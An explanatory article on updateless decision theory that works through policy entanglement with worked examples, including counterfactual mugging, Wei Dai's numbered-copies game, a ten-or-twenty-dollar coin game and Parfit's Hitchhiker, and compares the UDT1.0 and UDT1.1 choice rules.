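# Policy entanglement in updateless decision theory: when the best action at one decision point depends on behaviour elsewhere

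## Policies, branches and updateless choice

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent judges an action by how well things go across all the situations it might have faced, not only the one it now sees. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 on the forum LessWrong, mainly for problems in which somebody can predict what the agent would do and treats it accordingly. The idea of choosing a whole plan of action is older. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994, and to later work by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne.

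An updateless agent can sometimes settle each of its choices separately. At other times, the best action in one situation depends on what the agent does, or would do, in a situation it is not in. "Policy entanglement" is a descriptive label for this dependence, not an established technical term. The discussion of entangled choices here follows *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of ten posts on how an agent with limited computing power might approximate UDT by improving on a guess at its own behaviour. Diffractor is the pen name of Alex Appel. The interview podcast AXRP (2021) credits Appel and Vanessa Kosoy with developing infra-Bayesianism, a framework for making good decisions when the true environment may lie outside every hypothesis the agent can consider.

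### A small tree

A traveller wakes to rain with probability 0.3 and to dry weather with probability 0.7. After looking out of the window, the traveller either walks to work or waits for a minibus. The numbers on the right measure how good each outcome is.

```
                        walk   2
        rain (0.3)  --<
                        ride   6
start --<
                        walk   8
        dry  (0.7)  --<
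                        ride   5
```

A decision point is a situation in which the agent must choose an action. Decision points differ in what the agent has observed so far. The traveller has two, "I see rain" and "I see dry weather". A branch is one possible course of events, and the traveller occupies only one branch on any given morning. A policy assigns an action to every decision point, including those the agent never reaches, so the traveller has four deterministic policies, such as "ride in rain, walk in dry weather". A policy may also assign probabilities to actions. Let x be the probability that the traveller walks on seeing rain, and y the probability of walking on seeing dry weather.

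Game theorists use the same kind of tree. In the standard definition, which Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, set out, chance moves at some nodes and the player moves at others. Nodes that the player cannot tell apart form an "information set", which is a decision point under another name. To find the value of a policy, one takes each end of the tree, multiplies together the probabilities of all the moves that lead to it, multiplies the product by the utility at that end, and adds up the results. For the traveller this gives

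V = 0.3 [2x + 6(1 − x)] + 0.7 [8y + 5(1 − y)] = 5.3 − 1.2x + 2.1y.

V is the policy's prior expected utility, calculated with the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 that the traveller holds before looking out of the window. V always decreases as x rises and increases as y rises, so the best policy is to ride in rain and walk in dry weather, for a value of 7.4. A traveller who looks outside first and thinks only about today's weather reaches the same policy, since riding is worth 6 and walking 2 in the rain, while walking is worth 8 and riding 5 in the dry. Most everyday decisions are like this, so people rarely notice whether they are choosing before or after taking their observations into account.

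### Two rules

The first version of Dai's theory, now called UDT1.0, has the agent pick one action at a time. On making an observation o, the agent considers each available action a, asks how well things would go by the prior if it responded to o with a, and takes the action with the highest answer. Under the later version, UDT1.1, the agent first finds the policy with the highest prior expected utility and then does whatever that policy prescribes for o. In symbols, with U for utility and π for a policy:

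- UDT1.0: on observing o, choose the a that maximises E[U | my response to o is a].
- UDT1.1: find the π that maximises E[U | my policy is π]; on observing o, do π(o).

Neither expectation conditions on o. An updating agent would condition on it, and so would exclude the branches in which o does not occur from its calculation. Under the updateless rules, the agent uses the observation only to look up the corresponding entry of the policy.

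McAllister (2011) writes out the rules for UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 in full in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The agent cares about how a list of programs will run, and some of those programs may contain the agent's own algorithm. In UDT1.0, a function M(X, Y, E) gives the probability that the programs would produce the histories E if the algorithm returned output Y on input X. The value of Y is the sum of M(X, Y, E) U(E) over all E, where U(E) is the utility of E. In UDT1.1, the function becomes M(f, E), where f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and the agent maximises over f once, before any input arrives.

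How the programs run may depend on what the algorithm returns for many different inputs. An agent that evaluates one output for one input under UDT1.0 therefore needs some belief about its outputs for all the others, which the rule does not supply. Under UDT1.1, the mapping f fixes all the outputs together. Dai introduced UDT1.1 after finding a case in which agents following UDT1.0 can fail to coordinate with themselves. But UDT1.1 requires a much larger search. With two actions at each of 20 decision points, an agent following UDT1.0 compares two actions whenever it has to act, while an agent following UDT1.1 has 1,048,576 deterministic policies to compare.

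### Why choose by the prior

The usual defence of ignoring what one has just learned when evaluating an action starts with agents whose behaviour other people can predict. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher who can predict an artificial trading agent has written a computer virus. Once released, the virus will cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only when quite sure that the agent will pay. An agent that waits until the virus is released and then compares the two losses will pay, so the researcher, predicting this, releases it. If the agent instead has a settled policy of refusing, the researcher predicts the refusal and does not release the virus.

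Soares and Fallenstein also argue more generally that an agent that selects policies never does worse, judged by the prior, than an agent that updates, and sometimes does better. This is because it can always select the policy "do whatever looks best given what I observe" when that policy is the best one. It is also dynamically consistent, meaning that its earlier self never wants to overrule the choice its later self will make, so it doesn't need contracts or other devices to constrain its later choices.

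Not everyone agrees that V is the right thing to maximise. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of UDT, discusses a problem with two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the other only if it foresaw that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. The critique holds that the rational choice is to take both boxes, because the agent is then sure to get $1,000 more than by taking one, though it grants that nearly all the people who take one box leave as millionaires. On that view, the policy that pays best on average can still consist of irrational acts. This objection doesn't affect which choices interact once an agent does maximise V, so a critic of UDT can agree with every calculation below.

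### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case for updateless choice comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars. A smaller version, with a $10 payment and a $100 prize, makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

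Suppose the agent pays with probability x on seeing tails, and that Omega makes its forecast by running a faithful simulation of the agent in that position. The simulated agent then also pays with probability x, and

V = 0.5 × (−10x) + 0.5 × (100x) = 45x.

The same x appears in both halves of the sum. In a tree of the problem, the real agent sees tails and decides at a node on the tails branch, and the simulated agent sees the same thing and decides at a node on the heads branch. Neither agent can tell which one it is, so both nodes belong to one decision point. Some people dislike this tree because it treats Omega's forecast as if it were an observer with a situation of its own. But the value of 45x requires only that Omega forecasts well.

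An updating agent drops the heads branch and is left with −10x, so it refuses. An updateless agent pays. Nesov takes care to make paying as unattractive as possible: the toss is over, the game will not recur, and nothing else in the agent's world will change if the money goes. A symmetric variant removes part of the sting. Let Omega ask for $10 whichever way the coin falls, and afterwards hand over $100 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. With x as the probability of paying on tails and y as the probability of paying on heads,

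V = 0.5 × (−10x + 100y) + 0.5 × (−10y + 100x) = 45x + 45y.

An agent that pays on both sides is certain to end up with $90, rather than the nothing it would certainly get by always refusing. The payer no longer has to justify paying by appealing to money it might have received in another branch.

The symmetric variant also shows that actions can affect other branches without being entangled. Paying on tails costs $10 on tails and earns $100 on heads, and paying on heads does the reverse, so the entire benefit of each action falls in the other branch. Yet the agent can decide what to do on tails without knowing or guessing what it would do on heads, because paying on tails adds 45 to V for any value of y.

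The best action can also depend on the prior without depending on any other choice. A reader of Nesov's post invented a second figure, No-mega, who asks for nothing and rewards people who would have refused Omega. Let the agent meet No-mega with probability p, for a reward of $100, and Omega otherwise. Then

V = (1 − p) × 45x + p × 100(1 − x),

and each unit of x is worth 45 − 145p. Paying is best as long as p is below 9/29, or about 0.31, the threshold that another reader worked out for the same ten-to-one ratio of prize to payment. So UDT does not recommend paying come what may. An agent that thinks people who punish payers are common enough should refuse. It still has only one choice to make, and nothing for that choice to be entangled with.

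### The cross-term test

Take two decision points, with x the probability of some action at the first and y the probability of some action at the second. If each probability enters V at most to the first power, V has the form

V = a + bx + cy + dxy.

Raising x by one unit gains b + dy, which is b when y is 0 and b + d when y is 1. If both values are positive, the agent should set x to 1 whatever happens at the second decision point, and if both are negative, it should set x to 0. The best x depends on y exactly when b + dy changes sign as y goes from 0 to 1. If d = 0, V is affine (linear plus a constant), and the problem splits into two separate choices. This is the case in the traveller's original problem and in the symmetric mugging, where b = c = 45.

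A change to the traveller's problem brings in a cross term. The driver of the minibus knows the traveller well. On rainy mornings the driver comes only if the traveller is the sort of passenger who would also have ridden had the day been dry. If the traveller waits in the rain and no minibus comes, the outcome is worth 1. Waiting in the rain now yields 6 with probability 1 − y and 1 with probability y, so

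V = 0.3 [2x + (1 − x)(6 − 5y)] + 0.7 [8y + 5(1 − y)] = 5.3 − 1.2x + 0.6y + 1.5xy.

The gain from walking in the rain is −1.2 + 1.5y, which is negative when y is below 0.8 and positive when y is above it. A traveller who would ride on dry days should also ride in the rain, and one who would walk on dry days should also walk in the rain, because no minibus is coming. The best choice on a rainy morning therefore depends on what the same traveller would do on a dry one, as well as on the weather.

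A cross term makes the best action depend on behaviour elsewhere only if it is large enough to reverse the decision. Suppose a stranded traveller can find a taxi, so that waiting in vain is worth 3 instead of 1. Then d falls to 0.9, and the gain from walking in the rain ranges from −1.2 to −0.3. The loss from walking still depends on y, but waiting is always better.

The same test applies to y. The gain from raising y is c + dx, so the best y depends on x exactly when c and c + d have opposite signs. In the version without the taxi, c is 0.6 and c + d is 2.1. Both are positive, so the traveller should walk on dry days regardless of what happens in the rain. This is one-way dependence, because the best choice in the rain depends on the choice on dry days, but not the reverse. The traveller can therefore decide to walk on dry days first, then take y = 1 as given and find that walking is also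 best in the rain. This policy is worth 6.2.

Now make the dry walk less pleasant, worth 6 instead of 8, and leave everything else alone. The value becomes

V = 5.3 − 1.2x − 0.8y + 1.5xy,

and both gains change sign, since c is now −0.8 and c + d is 0.7. This is mutual dependence, in which each choice depends on the other and no order of solution suggests itself. The four deterministic policies compare as follows.

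| In rain | In dry weather | Value if the dry walk is worth 8 | Value if the dry walk is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ride | ride | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| ride | walk | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| walk | ride | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| walk | walk | 6.2 | 4.8 |

In the last column the best policy is to ride in all weathers. A traveller who walks in all weathers gets 4.8 and has to change both the wet-day and dry-day habits together to do better, because riding only in the rain gives 4.5 and riding only on dry days gives 4.1.

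The agent evaluates both choices with the same V, so the same d appears in both gains. When two choices depend on each other and d is positive, as it is for the traveller, each action makes the other more attractive, and the agent does best to take both or neither. When d is negative, each action makes the other less attractive, and the agent does best to take exactly one. A cycle in which the best first choice matches the second while the best second choice differs from the first cannot arise, because it would require two parties with different aims.

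### Higher powers

The four-term formula assumes that each probability enters V only once along any path. A predictor can break that assumption by responding to the probabilities themselves. Return to the counterfactual mugging and let Omega, on heads, find out the agent's probability x of paying and hand over 100x² dollars. The value of the policy is then

V = 50x² − 5x,

and the gain from a small increase in x is 100x − 5. The gain is negative below x = 0.05 and positive above it. Paying for certain is still the best policy, worth 45 as before. But an agent that takes for granted that it never pays, and asks whether to start paying a little more often, finds that it would lose by doing so. Whether paying more looks worthwhile now depends on how likely the agent already is to pay at this very decision point, without any second decision point in the problem.

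Powers also appear when an agent passes through the same decision point more than once without knowing it. Tewolde and colleagues give a small game in which both complications occur. The player chooses among left, centre and right at a first decision point, which can come up twice, and between X and Y at a second. Writing l and r for the probabilities of left and right, and q for the probability of X, the value is

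V = 5lrq + r(1 − q).

The gain from raising q is r(5l − 1). If r is above zero, the player should choose X when it plays left more than a fifth of the time and Y when it plays left less often. The four-term test no longer applies as it stands, but the underlying question is still whether the gain from an action changes sign when the agent's behaviour elsewhere changes. This gain is a partial derivative, the rate at which V changes when one probability changes and the rest of the policy stays fixed. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same derivative to express what an agent can expect from deviating once, at a single decision point, while following its policy everywhere else.

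Entanglement also makes good policies hard to find. When an agent remembers everything it has seen and done, and nobody responds to its policy, a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Without perfect memory the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Products of probabilities from different decision points are enough to make it hard. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) prove that it remains NP-hard even if the agent never meets the same decision point twice on one path, has just two actions at each, and faces a tree only four moves deep.

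## Two copies that must coordinate without talking

Wei Dai at first assumed that an agent could find the best overall policy by choosing the best response to each observation separately. In 2010 Dai published a counterexample. Omega tells an agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. The copies cannot talk to each other. Each must answer A or B, and Omega gives each copy $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. Both copies run the same program and have the same preferences.

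Let x be the probability that copy 1 answers A, and y the probability that copy 2 does. The answers differ with probability x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y, in which case the copies collect $20 between them, so

V = 20x + 20y − 40xy.

The gain from raising x is 20 − 40y, which is positive when y is below 1/2 and negative when y is above it. Copy 1 should therefore answer A if copy 2 will probably answer B, and B if copy 2 will probably answer A. The same goes for copy 2. Because the cross term is negative, the pair does best when exactly one copy answers A, which earns $20 whichever copy it is.

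### Why choosing one action at a time fails

To evaluate either answer, copy 1 of an agent that follows UDT1.0 needs a belief about what its program returns on input 2. Dai considered the two simplest beliefs it could have about how the two outputs are connected. If answering A to 1 implies answering A to 2, then by symmetry answering B to 1 implies answering B to 2, and both actions are worth nothing. If answering A to 1 implies answering B to 2, then by symmetry answering B to 1 implies answering A to 2, and both actions win the money. Either way, the copy has to break a tie, say by choosing the letter that comes first in the alphabet. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also answers A, so they get nothing, even though under the second belief each was certain of winning.

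An agent that has no idea what its copy will do sets y to 1/2. It is also indifferent, so the same tie-break leads it to the same result. One of Dai's readers asked whether the copies could randomise instead. If each tosses a fair coin, their answers differ half the time and V is 10. At x = y = 1/2 both gains are zero, so neither copy can change V by acting differently on its own, and an agent that examines one probability at a time finds no reason to change its policy. But if x rises by t while y falls by t, V becomes 10 + 40t², which reaches its maximum of 20 when t is 1/2.

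Dai's fix, UDT1.1, has the agent set its number aside and compare policies, which are whole mappings from numbers to answers. Of the four possible policies, two give the same answer to both numbers and are worth nothing, while "A for 1, B for 2" and "B for 1, A for 2" are each worth $20. The agent still needs a tie-break, but now applies it to policies. Both copies run the same program, so they choose the same policy, say "A for 1, B for 2". Each copy then looks up its own number in that policy, so copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B.

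The copies need their numbers, even though the numbers contain no information about the payoffs. Without them, the copies would share one decision point with a single probability x, and V would be 40x(1 − x), which is never more than 10. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty with two identical self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The taxis earn 2 if they split up and 1 if both make the same trip. If they have to follow the same strategy, their best option is for each to toss a coin, which gives an expected payoff of 1.5.

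Telling the members of a team apart doesn't always help so much. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose a, b or c. They earn 1 if all of them choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. Robots without numbers should all choose a, because if they tried for the larger payoff, the best they could do is each choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, which succeeds only about 39 per cent of the time. Numbered robots could earn slightly more by having robot 1 choose b and the rest choose c. But if they all start by choosing a, they won't find this arrangement by adjusting one robot at a time, because the first robot to switch would reduce the payoff to nothing.

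### Ten dollars or twenty

A coin-toss game contains the same sort of trap, but the mistake costs more. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

Let x be the probability that the agent chooses $20 on seeing heads, and y the probability that it does so on seeing tails. On heads, it receives $20 if both it and its simulated counterpart choose 20, and $10 if both choose 10. On tails the sum is the same, so it makes no difference whether the coin is fair:

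V = 20xy + 10(1 − x)(1 − y) = 10 − 10x − 10y + 30xy.

Always choosing $20 is worth $20, always choosing $10 is worth $10, and choosing differently on heads and tails is worth nothing. If x and y are the probabilities of choosing $20 on heads and on tails, the gain from raising x is −10 + 30y, so choosing $20 on heads is better only if y is above 1/3. An agent that assumes it would choose $10 on tails will therefore choose $10 on heads, and vice versa. "Always $10" is a local optimum because changing the choice on one side alone lowers the value from $10 to $0.

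The agent loses $10 only because it makes its two choices separately. The game has a single, obvious best policy, so the loss doesn't come from a tie. It doesn't come from updating either, because V is the same after heads as before the toss, and an agent that updated on the result would face the same calculation.

Whether an agent following UDT1.0 falls into the trap depends on how it thinks its choice and its counterpart's are connected. Let p be the probability that the counterpart chooses 20 if the agent chooses 20, and q the probability that the counterpart chooses 20 if the agent chooses 10. Choosing 20 is then worth 20p and choosing 10 is worth 10(1 − q), so the agent prefers 20 when 2p + q is greater than 1. If it regards the two choices as independent, p and q both equal y, so it prefers 20 when y is greater than 1/3, the same threshold as before. If it is sure that both copies would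 choose the same, p is 1 and q is 0, so it chooses 20 and avoids the trap, although the same belief makes it fail in Dai's game.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a version in which a single agent acts twice. The agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn and asks again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. The payoffs are half those of the coin game, so an agent that expects to choose red on its other turn will press red. Demski and colleagues point out that the problem depends on telling the agent which turn it is. If both turns looked the same, there would be one decision point, and an agent following UDT1.0 would compare two greens with two reds and press green every time. Dai's copies, by contrast, need their numbers in order to win.

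### A game among one's own possible selves

We can describe these failures in game theory by treating each decision point as a separate player, so the self that sees heads is one player and the self that sees tails is another. Each player controls one part of the policy, and all the players have the same utility function because the agent judges every action by V. An agent that follows UDT1.0 and assumes its choices are independent behaves like a single player who treats the others' moves as given and picks the best reply.

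A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. "Always 10" and "always 20" are both equilibria. In a game of this kind, the best policy must be an equilibrium, since any player who could gain by leaving it would raise V for everybody, and V would not have been at its highest. Emmons and colleagues trace this observation back to Marschak and Radner's 1972 work on the economics of teams. But an equilibrium isn't always the best policy. Players who agree completely about what they want can still be stuck in an equilibrium that all of them would like to leave, because leaving it takes two simultaneous changes. An updating agent's selves can be in a worse position, because they can also disagree about what to aim for. In the counterfactual mugging, for example, the self that sees tails would care only about the tails branch.

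Under UDT1.1, one player chooses the whole policy. Switching from "always 10" to "always 20" is then a single change worth $10, without passing through an intermediate policy.

Demski and colleagues doubt that a realistic agent could work like this. They study when an agent has no wish to rewrite its own decision procedure. The proof for UDT1.1 is short, but they find it unsatisfying because a single computation has already made all the decisions, so no part of the agent needs to trust any other. Real agents have to do some of their thinking when a situation arises, so Demski and colleagues prefer UDT1.0, which lets an agent be uncertain about its other choices. But to get a similar proof for UDT1.0, they need an assumption they call Policy Coordination, which says that whenever some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions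 to be at least as good as the action it takes. An agent that always chooses $10 in the coin game violates this assumption, since always choosing $20 is the better policy but choosing $20 looks worse to the agent whichever way the coin lands. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is too strong, because it gives the agent confidence in its own decisions without explaining where that confidence comes from.

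### Can the right beliefs do the work?

Tyrrell McAllister argued in a discussion on LessWrong that Dai's game does not require UDT1.1. UDT1.0 gets its probabilities from the function M, which Dai called "mathematical intuition", and McAllister's formal statement of the theory does not specify how M produces them. Suppose M assigns probability 1 to the other copy answering B when the input is 1, and probability 1 to the other copy answering A when the input is 2. Copy 1 then expects $20 from answering A and nothing from answering B, and copy 2 expects the opposite. Copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B, so they win the money and M's predictions are correct.

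Vladimir Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had picked the winning strategies first and then written them into M. The same method could produce an M that makes an agent take any action, even the worst, in any problem, so the existence of a successful M doesn't show how an agent would come to coordinate.

In reply, McAllister tried to derive a successful M from three conditions, without assuming the answer. M must predict with certainty what would follow from each output. The agent must receive the utility it expects. And if someone changed the program's output on only one input, the result must be the one that M predicted for that change. McAllister worked through the cases in Dai's game and found that exactly two versions of M meet all three conditions. The copies answer A and B under one version and B and A under the other, so both versions win.

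This argument is better than the first, but the coin game shows that it depends heavily on the example. Together, the three conditions require each self to be certain of what the other actually does and to make the best reply, which is a Nash equilibrium without randomising. Dai's game has two such equilibria, and both happen to be optimal. In the coin game, suppose M is certain on each side that the counterpart chooses 10. The agent chooses 10, receives the $10 it expected, and is right that switching to 20 on one side alone would have earned nothing. All three conditions hold, yet the agent gets only half the available money. McAllister did not expect the conditions to be enough in general, and thought the third would probably need to be replaced with something subtler.

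Nesov also objected that, even in Dai's game, two versions of M survive and it is unclear which one the agent has. McAllister answered that whoever builds the agent could use a tie-break, such as alphabetical order, as UDT1.1 does. Nesov replied that nobody gets to choose M's output for a particular game. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) supports this reading. It describes an algorithm that, on receiving an input, looks inside the programs it cares about and uses its mathematical intuition to form probabilities for each output it might give. M is therefore a general method of inference. If nothing in the problem favours "A and B" over "B and A", a sound method should leave the agent unsure which will happen. If the agent gives the two equal probability, it is back at y = 1/2 with a tie between its actions. Nesov did allow that M might find a slight reason to favour one, and that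 this might be enough to break the tie.

McAllister showed that agents following UDT1.0 can win Dai's game if they hold certain beliefs about each other, and that these beliefs are consistent. But each copy must start with the right belief about the other, and the two beliefs must differ, so arranging them means solving the same coordination problem again. UDT1.1 doesn't need these beliefs, only a tie-break that both copies share.

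### Reaching an equilibrium and choosing between equilibria

In the discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018), the LessWrong contributor cousin_it disputed the view that UDT1.1 is a device for selecting the best of several equilibria. The post suggests that when all the players in a game have the same utility function, a player can follow UDT without first proving that the others are copies, because "everyone follows UDT" is an equilibrium that gives each of them the highest possible expected utility. A commenter objected that this works only if the others also follow UDT, since a player whose partners have settled on a worse policy may do better to go along with them. cousin_it agreed that a player is at most justified in assuming that the others use UDT.

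Two games illustrate the difference between reaching an equilibrium and selecting one. In the matching game, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with buttons 1 and 2. Each wins $100 if both press 1, $200 if both press 2, and nothing otherwise. In the obedience game, an experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Each wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does.

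The table lists these two games alongside the earlier ones. In the matching game, x and y are the probabilities of pressing 2, and in the obedience game they are the probabilities of obeying. In both games, V is what each player wins.

| Game | V | Gain from raising x | Do the players see the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered copies | 20x + 20y − 40xy | 20 − 40y | no |
| Ten or twenty dollars | 10 − 10x − 10y + 30xy | −10 + 30y | no |
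| Matching | 100 − 100x − 100y + 300xy | −100 + 300y | yes |
| Obedience | 100x + 100y + 300xy | 100 + 300y | not always |

The matching game has the payoffs of the coin game multiplied by ten. It has two pure-strategy equilibria, one better than the other, so the players have to select between them. Even so, cousin_it held that UDT1.0 is enough here. Alice and Bob receive the same observation, so if they run the same algorithm, one output determines both presses, and the algorithm only has to compare $200 with $100. But cousin_it held that the obedience game does require UDT1.1, even though it has a single equilibrium and so involves no selection.

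A commenter found the claim about the obedience game puzzling, and the table supports the commenter. The gain from obeying is 100 + 300y, which is positive for every y. The cross term, 300xy, makes obeying worth more when the other player is more likely to obey, but obeying is the best action whatever the other player does. The choices are therefore not entangled, and an agent following UDT1.0 should obey unless it thinks its own obedience makes the other player's less likely.

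cousin_it's answer was that the two of them had different versions of UDT in mind. cousin_it was thinking of agents that act on proofs. On seeing an instruction to press button 1, such an agent following UDT1.0 looks for a theorem of the form "if everyone who receives this instruction obeys it, the utility is 500". It cannot easily prove one, because the other player may have received a different instruction, and the theorem would have to cover that player's response too. Under UDT1.1, the agent looks for theorems about complete mappings from instructions to presses, and "always obey" provably yields 500. In this setting, UDT1.1 lets the agent reach an equilibrium that it could not otherwise find.

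The distinction is sound, but the obedience game is hard because of the kind of theorem the agent looks for. An agent that also accepted upper and lower bounds could prove that obeying earns at least $100 and disobeying at most $100, and would obey. Bounds don't help Dai's copies, because each answer can earn anything from nothing to the full prize. The commenter also had a fair point about the matching game, which an agent following UDT1.0 solves only if it assumes that Alice's and Bob's choices are linked. In the coin game, the two functions are hard to separate because the selves see different things and also have both a good and a bad equilibrium. cousin_it granted that the distinction might become less clear once agents reason with probabilities instead of proofs.

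### Partners who are not copies

Dai considered the repair straightforward only where all the agents share the same source code and preferences, because the shared tie-break depends on this. One reader imagined Omega labelling the agents ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2. Two differently written programs might order the suits differently, and each could then choose a good policy that doesn't fit with the other's. Another reader had solved the original problem by noticing that A goes naturally with 1 and B with 2, and trusting the copy to do the same. Dai did not deny that this works, but was asking how to design an algorithm that would solve every such problem, and whether reasoning about the connections between agents' outputs could be enough by itself.

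Economists and philosophers call the matching game Hi-Lo, and it is also a problem for ordinary game theory. Weirich (2007), in *Initiating Coordination*, argues that players can know the payoffs, know that each of them will choose the best available act, and still lack sufficient reason to expect the better equilibrium. Weirich proposes that they maximise utility first among intentions and then among acts. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* treats it as an open question how separate agents that each follow UDT could predict and trust each other. It notes that most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium have them play the game repeatedly, in reality or in imagination.

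Coordination is even harder when the agents have different preferences. Dai described to McAllister a version of the problem in which two otherwise identical agents get nothing if they make the same choice. If their choices differ, one agent gets 5 and the other gets 4, depending on which agent makes which choice. Each agent prefers the outcome that gives it 5, so no single V ranks the two outcomes for both of them, and Dai could see no principled way for them to settle on one.

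## The rescued hitchhiker who might have survived alone

Each of Dai's numbered copies needed to know what the other would do. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, the dependence runs in only one direction. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver wants money, but the hitchhiker has none to hand, and nobody can enforce a payment after the ride. She therefore offers the ride only if she predicts that the hitchhiker will pay her in town. Once they arrive, should the hitchhiker go to the cash machine and pay?

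Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use the problem in *Functional Decision Theory* to argue for a close relative of UDT, in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. In their version, the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy, the fare is $1,000, and dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. A hitchhiker who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and one who would refuse loses $990,000.

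These figures assume that a hitchhiker without a ride dies, so they leave out anything the hitchhiker might do after the driver leaves. Diffractor points out that, strictly speaking, this behaviour can affect whether the hitchhiker should pay in town. The decision depends on the hitchhiker's chances of surviving in the desert and, in Diffractor's example, becoming king of a desert tribe.

### What the desert is worth

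Let the utility of reaching town and keeping the money be 0.5, and that of reaching town and paying be 0.4. Let D be the expected utility of staying in the desert. If the driver's forecast is right 99 per cent of the time, the two policies are worth:

- paying: 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × D = 0.396 + 0.01D
- refusing: 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × D = 0.005 + 0.99D

Paying is better when 0.98D is less than 0.391, or when D is below about 0.399. If dying is worth 0 and ruling the tribe is worth 0.9, the hitchhiker should refuse to pay only if the chance of becoming king is above about 44 per cent. If survivors of the desert end up merely as well off as someone who has paid the driver, the chance of survival has to be above 99.7 per cent for refusing to be better. The best choice does depend on D, but D changes the decision only for a hitchhiker with unusually good prospects in the desert, so most discussions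 of the problem can leave it out.

The hitchhiker in town cannot observe D, because D describes a branch in which the driver drove on. An infra-Bayesian agent makes the same comparison differently, using an update that tracks the value of the other branches.

The threshold also depends on the driver. If her forecast is right with probability p, whichever policy the hitchhiker has, paying is worth 0.4p + (1 − p)D and refusing is worth 0.5(1 − p) + pD. For p above 1/2, the hitchhiker should pay when

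D < 0.4 − 0.1 × (1 − p)/(2p − 1).

| Driver's accuracy | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Pay if D is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | D | 0.4 |
| 99% | 0.396 + 0.01D | 0.005 + 0.99D | 0.399 |
| 90% | 0.36 + 0.1D | 0.05 + 0.9D | 0.388 |
| 70% | 0.28 + 0.3D | 0.15 + 0.7D | 0.325 |
| 60% | 0.24 + 0.4D | 0.2 + 0.6D | 0.2 |

With a perfect driver, the hitchhiker compares paying in town with staying in the desert. As the driver's predictions become less accurate, the desert utility below which the hitchhiker should pay falls, slowly at first and then steeply. This threshold reaches zero when she is right five times in nine. Below that accuracy, even a hitchhiker who faces certain death in the desert, which has utility 0, should refuse to pay.

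The threshold falls because an inaccurate driver sometimes rescues people who then keep their money. If her only mistake were to abandon some people who would have paid, the threshold would stay at 0.4 however many she abandoned.

These figures also assume that the driver can foresee the result of any coin the hitchhiker tosses in town. Suppose instead that she simulates the hitchhiker, and that the simulated coin and the real one fall independently. If D is 0.4, a hitchhiker who pays on heads gets the ride half the time and pays half of those times, for a value of 0.425. Always paying is worth 0.4 and always refusing 0.401. Tossing the coin does better because the hitchhiker sometimes gets a ride after paying in the simulation and then doesn't pay in town. The calculations below again assume that the driver foresees the coin.

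### Settling the desert first

D depends partly on what the hitchhiker would do in the desert. Suppose there are two options: following a dry riverbed to the tribe's camp, which is worth 0.7 on average, or waiting by the road for another car, which is worth 0.1. Let x be the probability of paying in town and y the probability of walking to the camp. Then D = 0.1 + 0.6y, and

V = 0.104 + 0.293x + 0.594y − 0.588xy.

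The gain from raising x is 0.293 − 0.588y, which is positive when y is below about 0.498 and negative when y is above that. So the best choice in town depends on what the hitchhiker would do in the desert. The gain from raising y is 0.594 − 0.588x, which falls from 0.594 to 0.006 as x goes from 0 to 1. It stays positive, so walking to the camp is best whatever the hitchhiker would do in town.

| In town | In the desert | Value |
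|---|---|---|
| pay | wait | 0.397 |
| pay | walk | 0.403 |
| refuse | wait | 0.104 |
| refuse | walk | 0.698 |

The hitchhiker can therefore decide to walk before considering whether to pay. Setting y = 1 then makes the gain from paying −0.295, so the best policy is to walk in the desert and refuse in town. If there were no camp and waiting were the only option, the same procedure would give D = 0.1, and paying would be the best policy.

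Taking the choices in the wrong order, with a wrong guess about the desert, leads to a much worse policy. A hitchhiker in town who wrongly assumes that they would have waited by the road will pay, and so ends up with a policy worth at most 0.403 instead of 0.698. An overconfident hitchhiker who refuses to pay because they expect that they would have reached the camp, when they would really have waited by the road, has a policy worth 0.104 and would have got 0.397 by paying.

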